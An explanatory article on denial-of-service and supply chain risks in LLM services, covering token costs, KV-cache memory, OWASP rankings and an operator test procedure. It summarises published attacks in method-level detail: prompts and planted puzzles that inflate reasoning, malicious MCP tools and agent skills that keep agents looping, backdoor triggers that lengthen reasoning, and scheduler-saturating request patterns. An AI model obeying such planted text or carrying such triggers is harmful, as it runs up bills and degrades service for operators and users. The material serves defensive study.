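# Model denial of service and supply chain vulnerabilities in language model systems

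## How language model services use resources and what they are built from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants, search tools and automated agents on such models. Model denial of service and supply chain vulnerabilities are two risks to these services. In model denial of service, someone sends so many requests, or requests that need so much computation, that other users have to wait, the service stops, or its owner receives a ruinous bill. A supply chain vulnerability is a weakness in something the owner got from elsewhere, such as a model file, a dataset or a software package. Both names come from a list of security risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, first published in 2023.

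### The path of a request

When a customer asks an online shop's chatbot where a parcel is, the model reads much more than those few words. The shop's application adds its own instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps some documents from a database. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, arranges these into one text in the format the model learned in training. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Providers charge for the tokens the model reads and writes.

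The request goes to a server, often through a gateway. A gateway is software that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the access keys for them. The server runs the model on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Most of the model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

The server answers in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input, many tokens in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. A long input therefore increases the time to first token, as does a queue for the GPU. In decoding, the server generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, it keeps intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in GPU memory. This store, the KV cache, grows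 until the request ends. Decoding stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a limit set by the operator or the application.

At every decoding step, the GPU has to read the weights from its memory, which takes about as long for one request as for a few dozen. Servers therefore decode many requests together. With continuous batching, a server admits a new request as soon as another finishes, instead of waiting for the whole group. Batching greatly reduces the GPU time needed per answer, but it makes users depend on one another because their KV caches share the same memory. A few requests with very long texts can fill that memory, and new requests then have to queue.

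An organisation that uses a provider's model usually pays per token, with a higher price for output than for input. Some models generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer, and the provider charges for these even when the user never sees them. An organisation that runs a model on its own GPUs pays for the machines whether they are busy or idle. Excess load on these machines first causes delays, and it also raises the bill if the system rents extra machines automatically.

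### Why the cost is hard to know in advance

Ordinary web requests can also use a lot of computing resources, and a badly written database search may bring down a site. But the developer of a web page wrote the code that handles the request, and can usually measure the resources it uses and put a tight bound on them. With an LLM, the application can count the input tokens before the work starts, but not the output tokens, because the length of the answer depends on when the model produces its end marker. Most services also choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce answers of different lengths.

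At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs $0.004. If the same input produces 20,000 output tokens, the request costs $0.202, about fifty times as much.

A cap on output sets a worst case for one call, but it has to leave room for the longest legitimate answer, so the worst case stays far above the typical one. Reasoning models widen the gap. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites research in which such models produced long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2+3. A cap on one call also does not limit an agent's total use, because an agent calls the model repeatedly as it works through a task. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, another security company,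 that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations: further model calls, searches, code execution, and retries when a step fails.

None of this requires an attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than expected used up the available capacity and disrupted the service. Their source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so it is hard to know how much of the disruption came from the reasoning rather than the traffic.

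### Resource-exhaustion attacks

A resource-exhaustion attack deliberately uses a model service in a way that consumes excessive computing time, memory or money. It is called a denial of wallet when the harm is the bill rather than an outage. An agent accidentally stuck in a loop can run up the same bill, and most of the same protections apply.

Some attacks send many requests. Others make each request use a lot of resources, so the attacker needs only a few and limiting the number of requests does little to stop them. The attacker may not be the user. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM04*, the original entry on model denial of service, an LLM tool is collecting information to answer a harmless question when text on a web page leads it to request many more pages. Blocking the user's account would not help much in this case.

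OWASP also warned in that entry about streams of input longer than the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. This seems less dangerous than it sounds, because a server can count the tokens and reject the input before the GPU does any work. Inputs just below the limit, which OWASP also lists, are more serious because the server accepts them and processes them in full.

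Zhang and colleagues concentrate on attacks that lengthen the output, and divide them by how the model behaves. In "overthinking", the model stays on its task and stops normally, but after much needless elaboration. In "unbounded drift", it loses the task or the ability to stop, typically in a repetitive loop. A monitor that looks for repetition may detect a loop, but overthinking is harder to distinguish from a thorough answer to a hard question. Much of the evidence comes from "white-box" research, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internals, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this makes closed commercial services difficult to study. The white-box assumption is fairly realistic for a service built on a public model, since an attacker can download the same weights and experiment on them.

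### The parts a service takes from others

Very few organisations train a model from scratch or write the software that runs it. The table lists the parts that a service running its own copy of a model typically gets from outside sources.

| Part | Who controls it | What a malicious version can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer who trained the model, and anyone who later modifies, converts or re-uploads it | Everything the model writes, and any tool it can call |
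| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model | Often someone with no connection to the base model's developer | The same as the weights |
| Tokenizer | Whoever packaged the model | What the model reads, and how many tokens a text takes |
| Chat template | Whoever packaged the model | Every conversation, before the model reads it |
| Configuration code, program files that some models need for loading | Whoever packaged the model | The machine that loads the model, with the loading program's permissions |
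| Datasets | Their compilers, and the authors of the pages or contributions in them | The behaviour of any model that learns from them |
| Libraries | Their maintainers, and anyone who gets into the maintainers' accounts | The files, network connections and keys open to the program that uses them |
| Serving engine, the software that runs the model and batches requests | An open-source project or a vendor | The GPUs, the weights, and all prompts and answers |
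| Gateway | An open-source project or a vendor | The keys for every connected provider, and all traffic to them |
| Model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets | The company that runs it; uploaders control their own accounts | Which file people receive when they ask for a model by name |

A team that calls a provider's model over the internet manages fewer of these parts itself. The provider chooses the weights, tokenizer, template and serving engine, and the team has to trust it to choose well. The team still manages its own libraries, an API key and perhaps a gateway.

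Some parts in the upper half of the table can run code or do damage, although they may look like harmless data beside the software in the lower half. A chat template is a program, and some file formats for weights allow code to run when a program opens the file. Even weights that contain no code can do damage if the model has permission to send messages or change files. The parts also change at different times. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* describes serving engines, including the widely used vLLM, that let an operator download an adapter and apply it to a model already in service. A team may therefore be running something different from what it tested.

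A supply chain compromise occurs when an attacker alters or replaces one of these parts before it reaches the service. The operator then installs the compromised part during normal work. OWASP gives the example of attackers who used PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to trick developers into downloading a malicious dependency of PyTorch, a library for building and running models. OWASP's supply chain category also covers risks other than compromise. The examples in the original entry, *LLM05*, already included unintentional flaws in old packages, models that are no longer maintained, and unclear terms under which a provider may train on its customers' data.

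Data poisoning is the placing of harmful examples in data that a model will learn from. OWASP gives it its own category, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which covers data for the original training, for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), and for the numerical representations that search systems use. If a team downloads a poisoned dataset, the incident belongs in both this category and the supply chain category.

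### Where the two problems meet

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, lists outages and cost spikes among the possible effects of a bad component. A component can cause these problems in at least two ways.

A library runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so it can read any model provider key that the program can read. A malicious version can send the key to its author, who can then run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. These requests may also count against the owner's usage limits, in which case real customers get errors. Gateways are attractive targets because they hold many keys in one place. In March 2026, according to the security vendor Indusface, attackers compromised the gateway LiteLLM through a poisoned package. Other credentials can let an attacker remove usage limits. OWASP's original entry on denial of service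 cites an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, in which an attacker used a leaked administrator token to change the limits on how many requests its interface would accept.

The second route is through training. An attacker can train a model to waste resources by planting a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues describe several such attacks from research. One, a form of "sponge poisoning", makes a language model produce prolonged output. Two others, BadReasoner and BadThink, use triggers to lengthen the reasoning of models that reason before answering. The triggering request can be short, so a limit on input size would not stop these attacks, but a cap on output still works. Tests of whether the answers are correct may also miss the problem, since a model can reach the right answer after ten times the necessary reasoning.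 These attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and stolen keys look like a more pressing worry for most services.

### How OWASP has named and ranked the risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is the usual reference for these categories, and both their names and their order have changed.

| Risk | First list, 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive use of resources | 4th, as Model Denial of Service | 10th, as Unbounded Consumption | 6th |
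| Supply chain | 5th | 3rd | 4th |
| Poisoning | 3rd, as Training Data Poisoning | 4th, as Data and Model Poisoning | 5th |

The first column follows the list in Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, and the last follows SC Media's summary, published in partnership with OWASP. F5's *AI Security*, a comparison of the first two editions, treats Unbounded Consumption as a new name for Model Denial of Service. The definition also changed. The original began with an attacker who uses up resources, while OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that permits "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. The new definition places the fault in the missing limits, which the operator can address. The 2025 entry also added copying a model through its answers, which is a different kind of harm but also requires many requests.

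OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its LLM Top 10 at the beginning of August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document at length, attributes the rise of the unbounded consumption entry to a new emphasis on cost asymmetry, meaning that attackers can cause "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The entry now calls for limits based on token counts, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt a runaway agent.

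Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to categorize. The final ranking gives the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave the vote more weight because one noisy year of data might otherwise override the experience of hundreds of people.

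According to Invicti, the two measures disagreed most about misinformation, meaning false but believable output, which ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident data. They also disagreed about prompt injection, in which text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Practitioners voted it first, but by incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. Its first place in the final list shows that OWASP did not simply average the ranks. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between the two measures, would have ranked above it. OWASP must have applied the weights to something finer than rank, such as shares of votes and of incidents, or used judgement to adjust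 the order at the end.

OWASP explains the gap over prompt injection by saying that "teams fight injection hard" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*), so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible but difficult to test, because a low count could result from good defences, a rare problem or poor reporting.

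Poor reporting probably matters a good deal for resource exhaustion. Vulnerability databases record flaws in specific software, so they suit malicious packages and unsafe libraries better than unexpected bills, which companies have little reason to disclose. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told Mello before the 2025 edition that the standard descriptions in such databases suited LLM risks badly. The vote is also biased, because many of the companies Wilson saw taking an interest in that revision were AI security startups with products to sell.

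Supply chain risk moved from third to fourth on the list because excessive agency, the risk from models with too many permissions, moved above it. Positions are relative, so the drop does not mean that the supply chain became safer. A general ranking is also a poor guide to the risks of a particular service. A small company that uses one provider's model to offer a free public chatbot has few outside components but is highly exposed to denial of wallet. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines for forty staff is much less exposed to denial of wallet and should worry about the model file first.

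## Estimating how much one request or task can cost

When a provider charges by the token, one call to a model costs

input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Reasoning tokens count as output. At illustrative prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, a 100-token question with a 300-token answer costs $0.00005 + $0.00045 = $0.0005. The same question with 32,000 tokens of output costs about $0.048, about 96 times as much.

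Even a few such answers can nearly double the bill. If one request in a hundred runs to 32,000 tokens at these prices, the average cost per request rises from $0.0005 to almost $0.001.

An agent's calls become more expensive as it works. Each call normally includes the whole history so far: the instructions, the agent's earlier output and the results from its tools. If the first call reads c tokens and each call adds d tokens to the history, then k calls read a total of

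k × c + d × k(k − 1)/2

input tokens. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added each time, ten calls read 145,000 tokens and forty calls read 1,180,000. Four times as many calls need about eight times as much input. Many providers give a discount on input that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. The discount makes rereading cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows in the same way.

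It also matters who pays. An attacker with an ordinary account at a model provider pays for every token, so a long answer mostly hurts the attacker's own budget. The financial damage falls on someone else when a company offers a free chatbot, when a service charges a flat monthly fee, or when the attacker controls a document or tool that another person's agent uses. (Long answers can also delay other users, which is a separate problem.)

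### Answers that do not stop

At every decoding step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the end-of-sequence token, which ends the answer. If that token had the same probability, p, at every step, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long, so halving p would double the length. In a real model, the probability is tiny in the middle of a sentence and rises when the answer looks complete. An attacker searches for input that keeps it low throughout. Repetition helps the attacker because a model that starts repeating itself becomes more likely to continue, according to research that Zhang and colleagues review.

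Anyone who can send text to the model can try this. The author of a document the model reads can try it too, but has less control over the surrounding text. Someone who supplies the weights can also train the model not to stop.

The idea predates chatbots. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. According to *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), they raised both by up to 6,000 times in online translation services. Engorgio, a 2025 attack on language models, uses the model's internals to find prompts that suppress the end marker. Crabs, from the same year, needs only ordinary access, but its prompts took about 2,500 tokens each in a comparison by Wang and colleagues, so a limit on input length would hinder the attack.

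*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for comparing attacks that need no access to a model's internals. It has two main measures. The over-generation factor is the length of the output divided by the model's context window, so a factor of 2 means that the model wrote twice as many tokens as its window holds. The stall rate is the share of runs that reach the output limit without producing an end marker.

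EOGen and RL-GOAL are two tested methods of finding prompts that make a model produce long outputs. EOGen begins with 20 prompts, each made of three to seven tokens that resemble English words. It keeps the half that produce the longest outputs, then recombines and randomly alters them to make the next set. RL-GOAL uses reinforcement learning to train a small separate model to write prompts of up to 64 tokens that keep the target model generating.

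The most vulnerable target was Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a context window of 4,096 tokens. EOGen's prompts reached an average factor of 1.39 on it, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions. RL-GOAL's added text raised the average factor from 0.66 to 2.70, or from 2,687 to 11,061 output tokens, and 46% of its runs stalled.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Manu and colleagues let outputs run to about four times the context window. A serving engine that ends a request when its input and output fill the window would keep the factor below 1. They also sent EOGen's prompts to the model without the instructions that an application would add. When the same prompts followed an ordinary instruction, the factor on Phi-3 fell to 0.74.

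Two of EOGen's three targets were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to answer a question and then stop. On one, DeepSeek-Coder, EOGen's average factor of 0.49 was no better than the 0.50 from random short phrases, although Manu and colleagues write that EOGen beat the baselines on every model. RL-GOAL never made the chat version of Llama 2 stall, but it raised the model's average output from 369 to 2,055 tokens. For a service that pays by the token, this may be the more useful result, because an attack can multiply the cost several times even when the answer is far from endless.

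In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial services through their normal interfaces. Searching for a prompt by trial and error is inefficient, partly because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. ThinkTrap instead searches among lists of 20 numbers, which a program can adjust gradually. A fixed random calculation turns each list into the numerical representations of 20 tokens, and the program picks the nearest real tokens from a public model's vocabulary. It then sends the resulting prompt to the service and chooses the next lists using only the number of tokens in the answer.

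In mid-2025, Li and colleagues searched for prompts that make models produce long outputs, testing eight models. On four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a search that used 10,000 output tokens found a prompt that produced more than 4,000. The other models needed up to 100,000 tokens. They calculated that the search cost about two cents for DeepSeek-R1 and ten cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

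ThinkTrap capped output at 4,096 tokens in its commercial tests, although its subtitle refers to "infinite thinking". An answer of that length costs about four cents at the price Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $10 per million output tokens. That length is not exceptional for a reasoning model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash used up to 6,775 tokens on unaltered competition mathematics problems. ThinkTrap does show that a cheap search can find a 20-token prompt that reliably produces a long answer, and that the attacker can then reuse the prompt.

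A prompt that makes one model produce long output often fails on another. Li and colleagues optimized prompts for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Llama, then tested them on other models. Other Llama models and most unrelated models produced fewer than 800 tokens. The prompts worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers may therefore give it the same weakness.

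### Reasoning that goes on too long

Reasoning models are easier targets because long output is part of their normal work. A user can send an ordinary-looking question that lacks a necessary number, and the model may try one interpretation after another instead of replying that there is no answer.

Someone who writes a document that an application will retrieve can also do this by putting a difficult puzzle in it. OverThink, an attack Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. The model uses reasoning tokens on the puzzle and can still answer the user's real question correctly. The attacker needs no account with the service and may never learn who paid for the tokens.

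The effect depends heavily on the model. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, reproduced a version of OverThink with the puzzle in the user's message. Average output on one set of tasks rose from 638 to 8,743 tokens with Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering. With Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning stage, it rose only from 260 to 389.

Wang and colleagues automated the search for confusing questions. Their program splits mathematics problems into premises and a final question, then swaps parts between problems, deletes a premise or inserts one from elsewhere. It sends the altered problems to the model and creates the next generation from them, favouring those that produce the longest reasoning and the most signs of hesitation. Five generations take about 60 queries.

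Their largest reported increase is for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, where the longest answers became 26.1 times as long, rising from 467 to 12,206 tokens. The average rose almost as steeply, from 355 to 8,817. Other models' answers grew less. OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.9 times as many tokens on the altered MATH problems as on the originals. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 455 to 594.

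Even without the genetic algorithm, MATH problems from which people had removed a necessary premise brought DeepSeek-R1's average to 4,323 tokens in the same tests, twelve times the baseline. The algorithm roughly doubled that. A customer who forgets to mention a figure could set off the same behaviour, so a service should expect some of this extra token use even if nobody attacks it.

The baselines also vary between tests. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 202 tokens on the original SVAMP problems in the paper's main results, but 685 in a separate test. With the higher baseline, the main increase for that model and dataset would be about 5 times instead of 18.

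In that separate test, Wang and colleagues checked whether an attacker could do the searching on a cheaper model. They developed problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and sent them unchanged to the four large ones. Average output on SVAMP rose by 2.3 to 8.1 times. Confusing questions thus seem to transfer better than ThinkTrap's strings of tokens, perhaps because many reasoning models react similarly to an unanswerable problem. An attacker can then prepare the questions on a private machine, where the target's operator cannot notice the search.

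*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) targets the opening words of the model's output, because it is hard to find a prompt that controls thousands of tokens when one unexpected token can send the rest in a different direction. The attack searches for a 20-token prefix that makes the model likely to begin with a short phrase expressing doubt or a change of approach. To make the effect last, the search also favours prefixes that keep the model's later reasoning tied to that phrase and the model's word choice uncertain.

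On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the attack raised the average output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 424 to 13,346 tokens, 31.5 times as many. This version requires the model's weights. Another version works without the weights and reached 18.5 times, but its search still needs the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens. ThinkTrap needs only the length of the answer.

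The larger QwQ-32B was much less affected. Its average on the same problems rose from 991 to 3,298 tokens. In the same comparison, a simple heuristic prompt produced most of that increase without elaborate optimization, raising the average to 2,634 tokens.

Miao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average output length. The proof assumes that the quantities in their search keep the probability of the end marker low at every unfinished step. Whether this assumption holds is the main question, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

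Unlike OverThink, Chatter Attack often prevents the model from answering correctly. The small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4% on GSM8K and from 92.5% to 16.4% on the harder MATH-500, mainly because many runs hit the output limit before reaching a final answer. This would not matter to someone attacking a free chatbot directly, but it would matter to someone who put the attack in a document to run up bills unnoticed, because users would soon complain.

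### Chains of tool calls

An agent that makes n calls, each limited to M output tokens, can produce up to n × M output tokens, and it also has to reread its growing history.

The operator of a third-party tool is well placed to exploit this. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a tool supplies a written description of itself and can return its results as text. The operator controls both texts and doesn't need access to the model, the agent's code or the user's message. The agent only has to pick the tool for an ordinary task.

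Zhou and colleagues modified ordinary MCP tools to return their genuine results only after the agent had completed several stages of a supposed procedure. At each stage the agent had to write out a long list of numbers, and if the list was incomplete, the tool requested it again. A search program tried many wordings of the tool's messages to find ones that kept the agent busy and still let it finish the task.

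The evaluation covered six models and 464 queries, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens per generation. The often-quoted 658-fold increase comes from Mistral Large on one of the two query sets, where average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens. In 78.2% of those queries, the model went through the long chain and still solved the task, compared with a normal success rate of 83.8%. The smallest increase for any model was 65.5-fold. Checking the final answers would reveal little, and safety models that reviewed the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

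The abstract describes the 658-fold figure as an increase in cost per query, but the figure counts only output tokens. For a rough estimate of the increase in money, suppose that every call includes 3,000 tokens of instructions, at the illustrative prices above. An ordinary task takes two calls, one to use the tool and one to answer, and costs about $0.003, nearly all of it for input. The attacked task takes six tool calls and a final answer, with the long lists spread evenly over the six tool calls. It costs about $0.20, more than half of it for rereading the lists. The attack therefore multiplies the cost in money by about 63, roughly a tenth of the 658-fold increase in output tokens.

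The experiment also used a simulator, with queries that needed only one tool. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried the same kind of staged procedure in a real installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They put it in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that adds an ability to the agent. Users can install strangers' skills from a public registry with a single command. The table gives the cost of an ordinary request and of one under the most aggressive version of the attack.

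| Model | Ordinary request | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

The increases are far below 658 times for at least two reasons. First, an ordinary OpenClaw request is already large, at 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because the agent sends its instructions, its tool descriptions and the text of every enabled skill with each call. Second, the agents could run code, so they wrote short scripts to generate thousands of numbers instead of writing them out. Gemini's total output stayed below 1,300 tokens, but its input rose from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens as it reread the history and dealt with each new stage. An operator who monitored only output length would have missed nearly all of the added cost.

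The Claude run was the most expensive in the experiment, and it failed to return the expected result. An operator who measures costs only for successful tasks will leave runs like this out of the figures.

Even these lower figures probably overstate the cost in dollars. Dong and Lu used list prices from July 2026 and charged cached input at the full rate, although most of the input was cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, Claude's input bill would have risen by about 3.1 times instead of 5.1. The increase also depends on which runs are compared. For one matched pair of Gemini runs, the paper reports that tokens increased by 8.9 times, compared with 16.4 times in the main results.

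### What the multiples compare

These attacks have no standard measure, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. The range within each study is more informative. The increases below come from the averages or medians each study reports. ThinkTrap is absent because it compares its attack with other attacks, not with ordinary prompts.

| Study | Models | Measure | Largest increase | Smallest increase |
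|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manu and colleagues, RL-GOAL | Four small open models from 2023–2024 | Output tokens | 5.6 times | 1.9 times |
| Wang and colleagues | Four reasoning models from 2025 | Output tokens | 24.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Miao and colleagues, with access to weights | Three open reasoning models from 2025 | Output tokens on mathematics problems | 31.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six models from 2024–2025 | Output tokens over a whole task | 658 times | 65.5 times |
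| Dong and Lu | Three models from 2025–2026 | Cost at list prices | 14.8 times | 2.75 times |

The biggest multiples tend to occur where the ordinary answer is very short, so they are a poor guide to the size of a bill. Someone setting a budget should look at the absolute number of tokens first. The attack by Wang and colleagues multiplied the average output of Qwen3-Thinking on MATH by only 3.6, because that model already used 3,618 tokens on the original problems. But the resulting 13,007 tokens exceeded the 8,817 that DeepSeek-R1 produced after an almost 25-fold increase.

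Output caps also affect the results. When an attack reaches the cap, as ThinkTrap did at 4,096 tokens, the measured length mainly reflects the cap the researchers chose. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the same prompt could produce a much longer answer, or the model might stop at 5,000. Which would happen cannot be determined from this experiment.

Most of the models in the table are now out of date, and it is unclear whether their successors are safer. Developers have an incentive to reduce needless reasoning, since it costs them money too, but newer models can also write longer answers. Li and colleagues failed to attack several early models, including Llama 2, and believe these models could not produce long enough answers. The most recent models in the table are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the experiment by Dong and Lu. For a realistic agent with current software, an increase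 of 3 to 15 times is a better starting assumption than several hundred, though that experiment covers only one agent program and one attack design.

### Measuring a service's own worst case

An operator can better estimate how much one task can cost by calculating the maximum that the service's limits allow and testing how close real inputs come to it.

1. **Record what ordinary tasks cost.** For each task, add up the input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens over all its calls, and apply the current prices. Include failed tasks, retries and any fees for tools. Note the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum, as an average can hide a few very expensive tasks.

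2. **Calculate the ceiling.** Suppose that the context window is 128,000 tokens, the output cap is 8,000 and the software stops an agent after 25 calls. The most expensive call then has 120,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. At the illustrative prices this comes to $0.072 per call, or $1.80 per task. Count only limits that software enforces, because a model may ignore an instruction to be brief. If nothing limits the number of calls, the task has no ceiling. To find the possible loss in a day, multiply by the number of tasks that one account can start and the number of accounts that one person can open.

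3. **Prepare difficult inputs.** Start with the longest and hardest legitimate requests. Add questions with missing or contradictory information, and documents that contain an unrelated puzzle. For an agent, build a harmless test tool that returns errors, partial results and requests for more information. Prompts from published attacks are a weak substitute, since many of them work only on the model for which someone developed them.

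4. **Test the complete application.** Use the same instructions, tools, output cap and reasoning settings as the live service. A test of the model alone leaves out the history that an agent rereads and the text of its installed skills, which accounted for much of the cost in OpenClaw. Run the test with a separate key and a low spending limit.

5. **Run enough trials.** An input that behaves well once may not do so again. If one run in a hundred gets out of control, ten runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These should include many different inputs, because Manu and colleagues found that a small share of prompts accounted for most of the stalls.

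6. **Compare the results in money.** For each input, record the highest cost, the share of runs that reached a limit, and the cost of the same task without the added difficulty. The highest result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker can go on searching after the tester has stopped. If the service could not afford the calculated ceiling, it needs tighter limits even when every test stayed well below it. Repeat the test after a change of model, price, reasoning setting or tool.

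## Keeping one user's load from delaying everyone else

A resource-intensive request always adds to the operator's costs, but whether it delays other users depends largely on how much GPU memory remains for their KV caches. An organisation that runs its own model can calculate this amount.

### How much memory a request takes

In a model with standard attention, the size of the KV cache per token, in bytes, is

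2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each layer stores both keys and values. A KV head is one of several sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Qwen's configuration file lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and a 16-bit number format, which takes 2 bytes per number. The cache therefore takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 KB, per token. The file also lists 32 attention heads, but groups of four share their keys and values, so using 32 in the formula instead of 8 overestimates the cache fourfold.

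Suppose the model runs on a GPU with 48 GB of memory and the serving engine may use 90% of it, or 43.2 GB. The model files take up 16.4 GB, leaving 26.8 GB. That is enough for roughly 180,000 tokens, or slightly fewer because the engine also needs some working memory. About 150 requests fit if each has 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. If each has 32,000 tokens in total, only five fit, because six would need 192,000.

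### What happens when the memory runs out

The serving engine's scheduler decides which requests run. In vLLM, it keeps one queue of waiting requests and one group of running requests. It normally admits requests in order of arrival, if the batch has a free place and there is enough memory. It allocates memory in small blocks as each answer grows, rather than reserving enough for the whole answer in advance. This lets more requests run at once, but memory may run out before they finish.

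If the first request in the queue does not fit, the default scheduler stops there, even when smaller requests further back would fit. This is called head-of-line blocking. If the running requests need more memory than is left, the scheduler preempts one, usually the newest, by evicting it and putting it at the front of the queue.

According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the current version of vLLM normally deletes the evicted request's cache and recomputes it later, which has lower overhead than copying it to main memory and back. But if the request had reached 20,000 tokens, vLLM must process all of them again before continuing it. Another user's answer may trigger this by needing just one more block of memory.

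Long inputs can delay other users even when there is plenty of memory, because their answers may pause while the GPU is busy with prefill. To limit this, vLLM splits long inputs into chunks and prioritizes decoding. The operator sets how many tokens the GPU may process per step. A budget of about 2,000 keeps answers flowing smoothly, while a larger one shortens the time to first token. vLLM recommends more than 8,192 for the best throughput. Chunking spreads out the computation but doesn't reduce the memory that the finished cache occupies.

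### Why long answers often delay nobody

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested Qwen3-8B on vLLM with a 48 GB GPU, the 90% setting used above, and up to 16 requests per batch. When 50–75% of the requests used LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3–5.7%.

Continuous batching explains this result. A very long answer occupies one place, but the other places free up as shorter answers finish. Wang and colleagues derive that one hostile request delays another user, on average, by at most its prefill time divided by the number of places. This limit does not depend on the length of the hostile answer. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, it is about 6 milliseconds.

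The derivation assumes spare capacity and free memory, and it covers only one hostile request. Sixteen endless answers would take all 16 places, and everyone else would have to wait no matter how much memory was free.

Other users' answers did slow slightly in the experiment, with each token taking about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer to arrive. The GPU reads the KV caches of all running requests at every decoding step, so each step takes longer as their total size grows.

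These findings don't necessarily contradict earlier studies of latency attacks, some of which report that answers take 7 to 10 times as long, because the time a hostile answer takes is different from the delay it causes other users. The two are close on a server that waits for a whole group of requests to finish, but with continuous batching the attacker may be the only person who waits.

The operator still pays for the hostile requests in either case. If their answers hold 12 of 16 places, three-quarters of the places produce useless text. Customers may not notice while the remaining four are enough for them, but the GPU can serve fewer people. An organisation that buys tokens from a provider is billed for every token, even if none of its users are delayed.

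### Filling the shared memory

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack on the scheduler, called Fill and Squeeze. They describe three states:

- **Idle:** There is enough free memory to admit new requests promptly, although the GPU may be busy.
- **Saturated:** The memory is nearly full. The first waiting request does not fit, and everyone behind it waits too.
- **Thrashing:** The scheduler repeatedly evicts requests and rebuilds their caches. The GPU spends time on work it has already done, and memory fills again soon after it becomes free.

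The "fill" part of the attack saturates memory with long answers. The "squeeze" part then adds small requests so that the system keeps evicting requests and rebuilding them. The attacker needs few resources to send the small requests, but the evicted ones may be long and take a lot of computation to rebuild.

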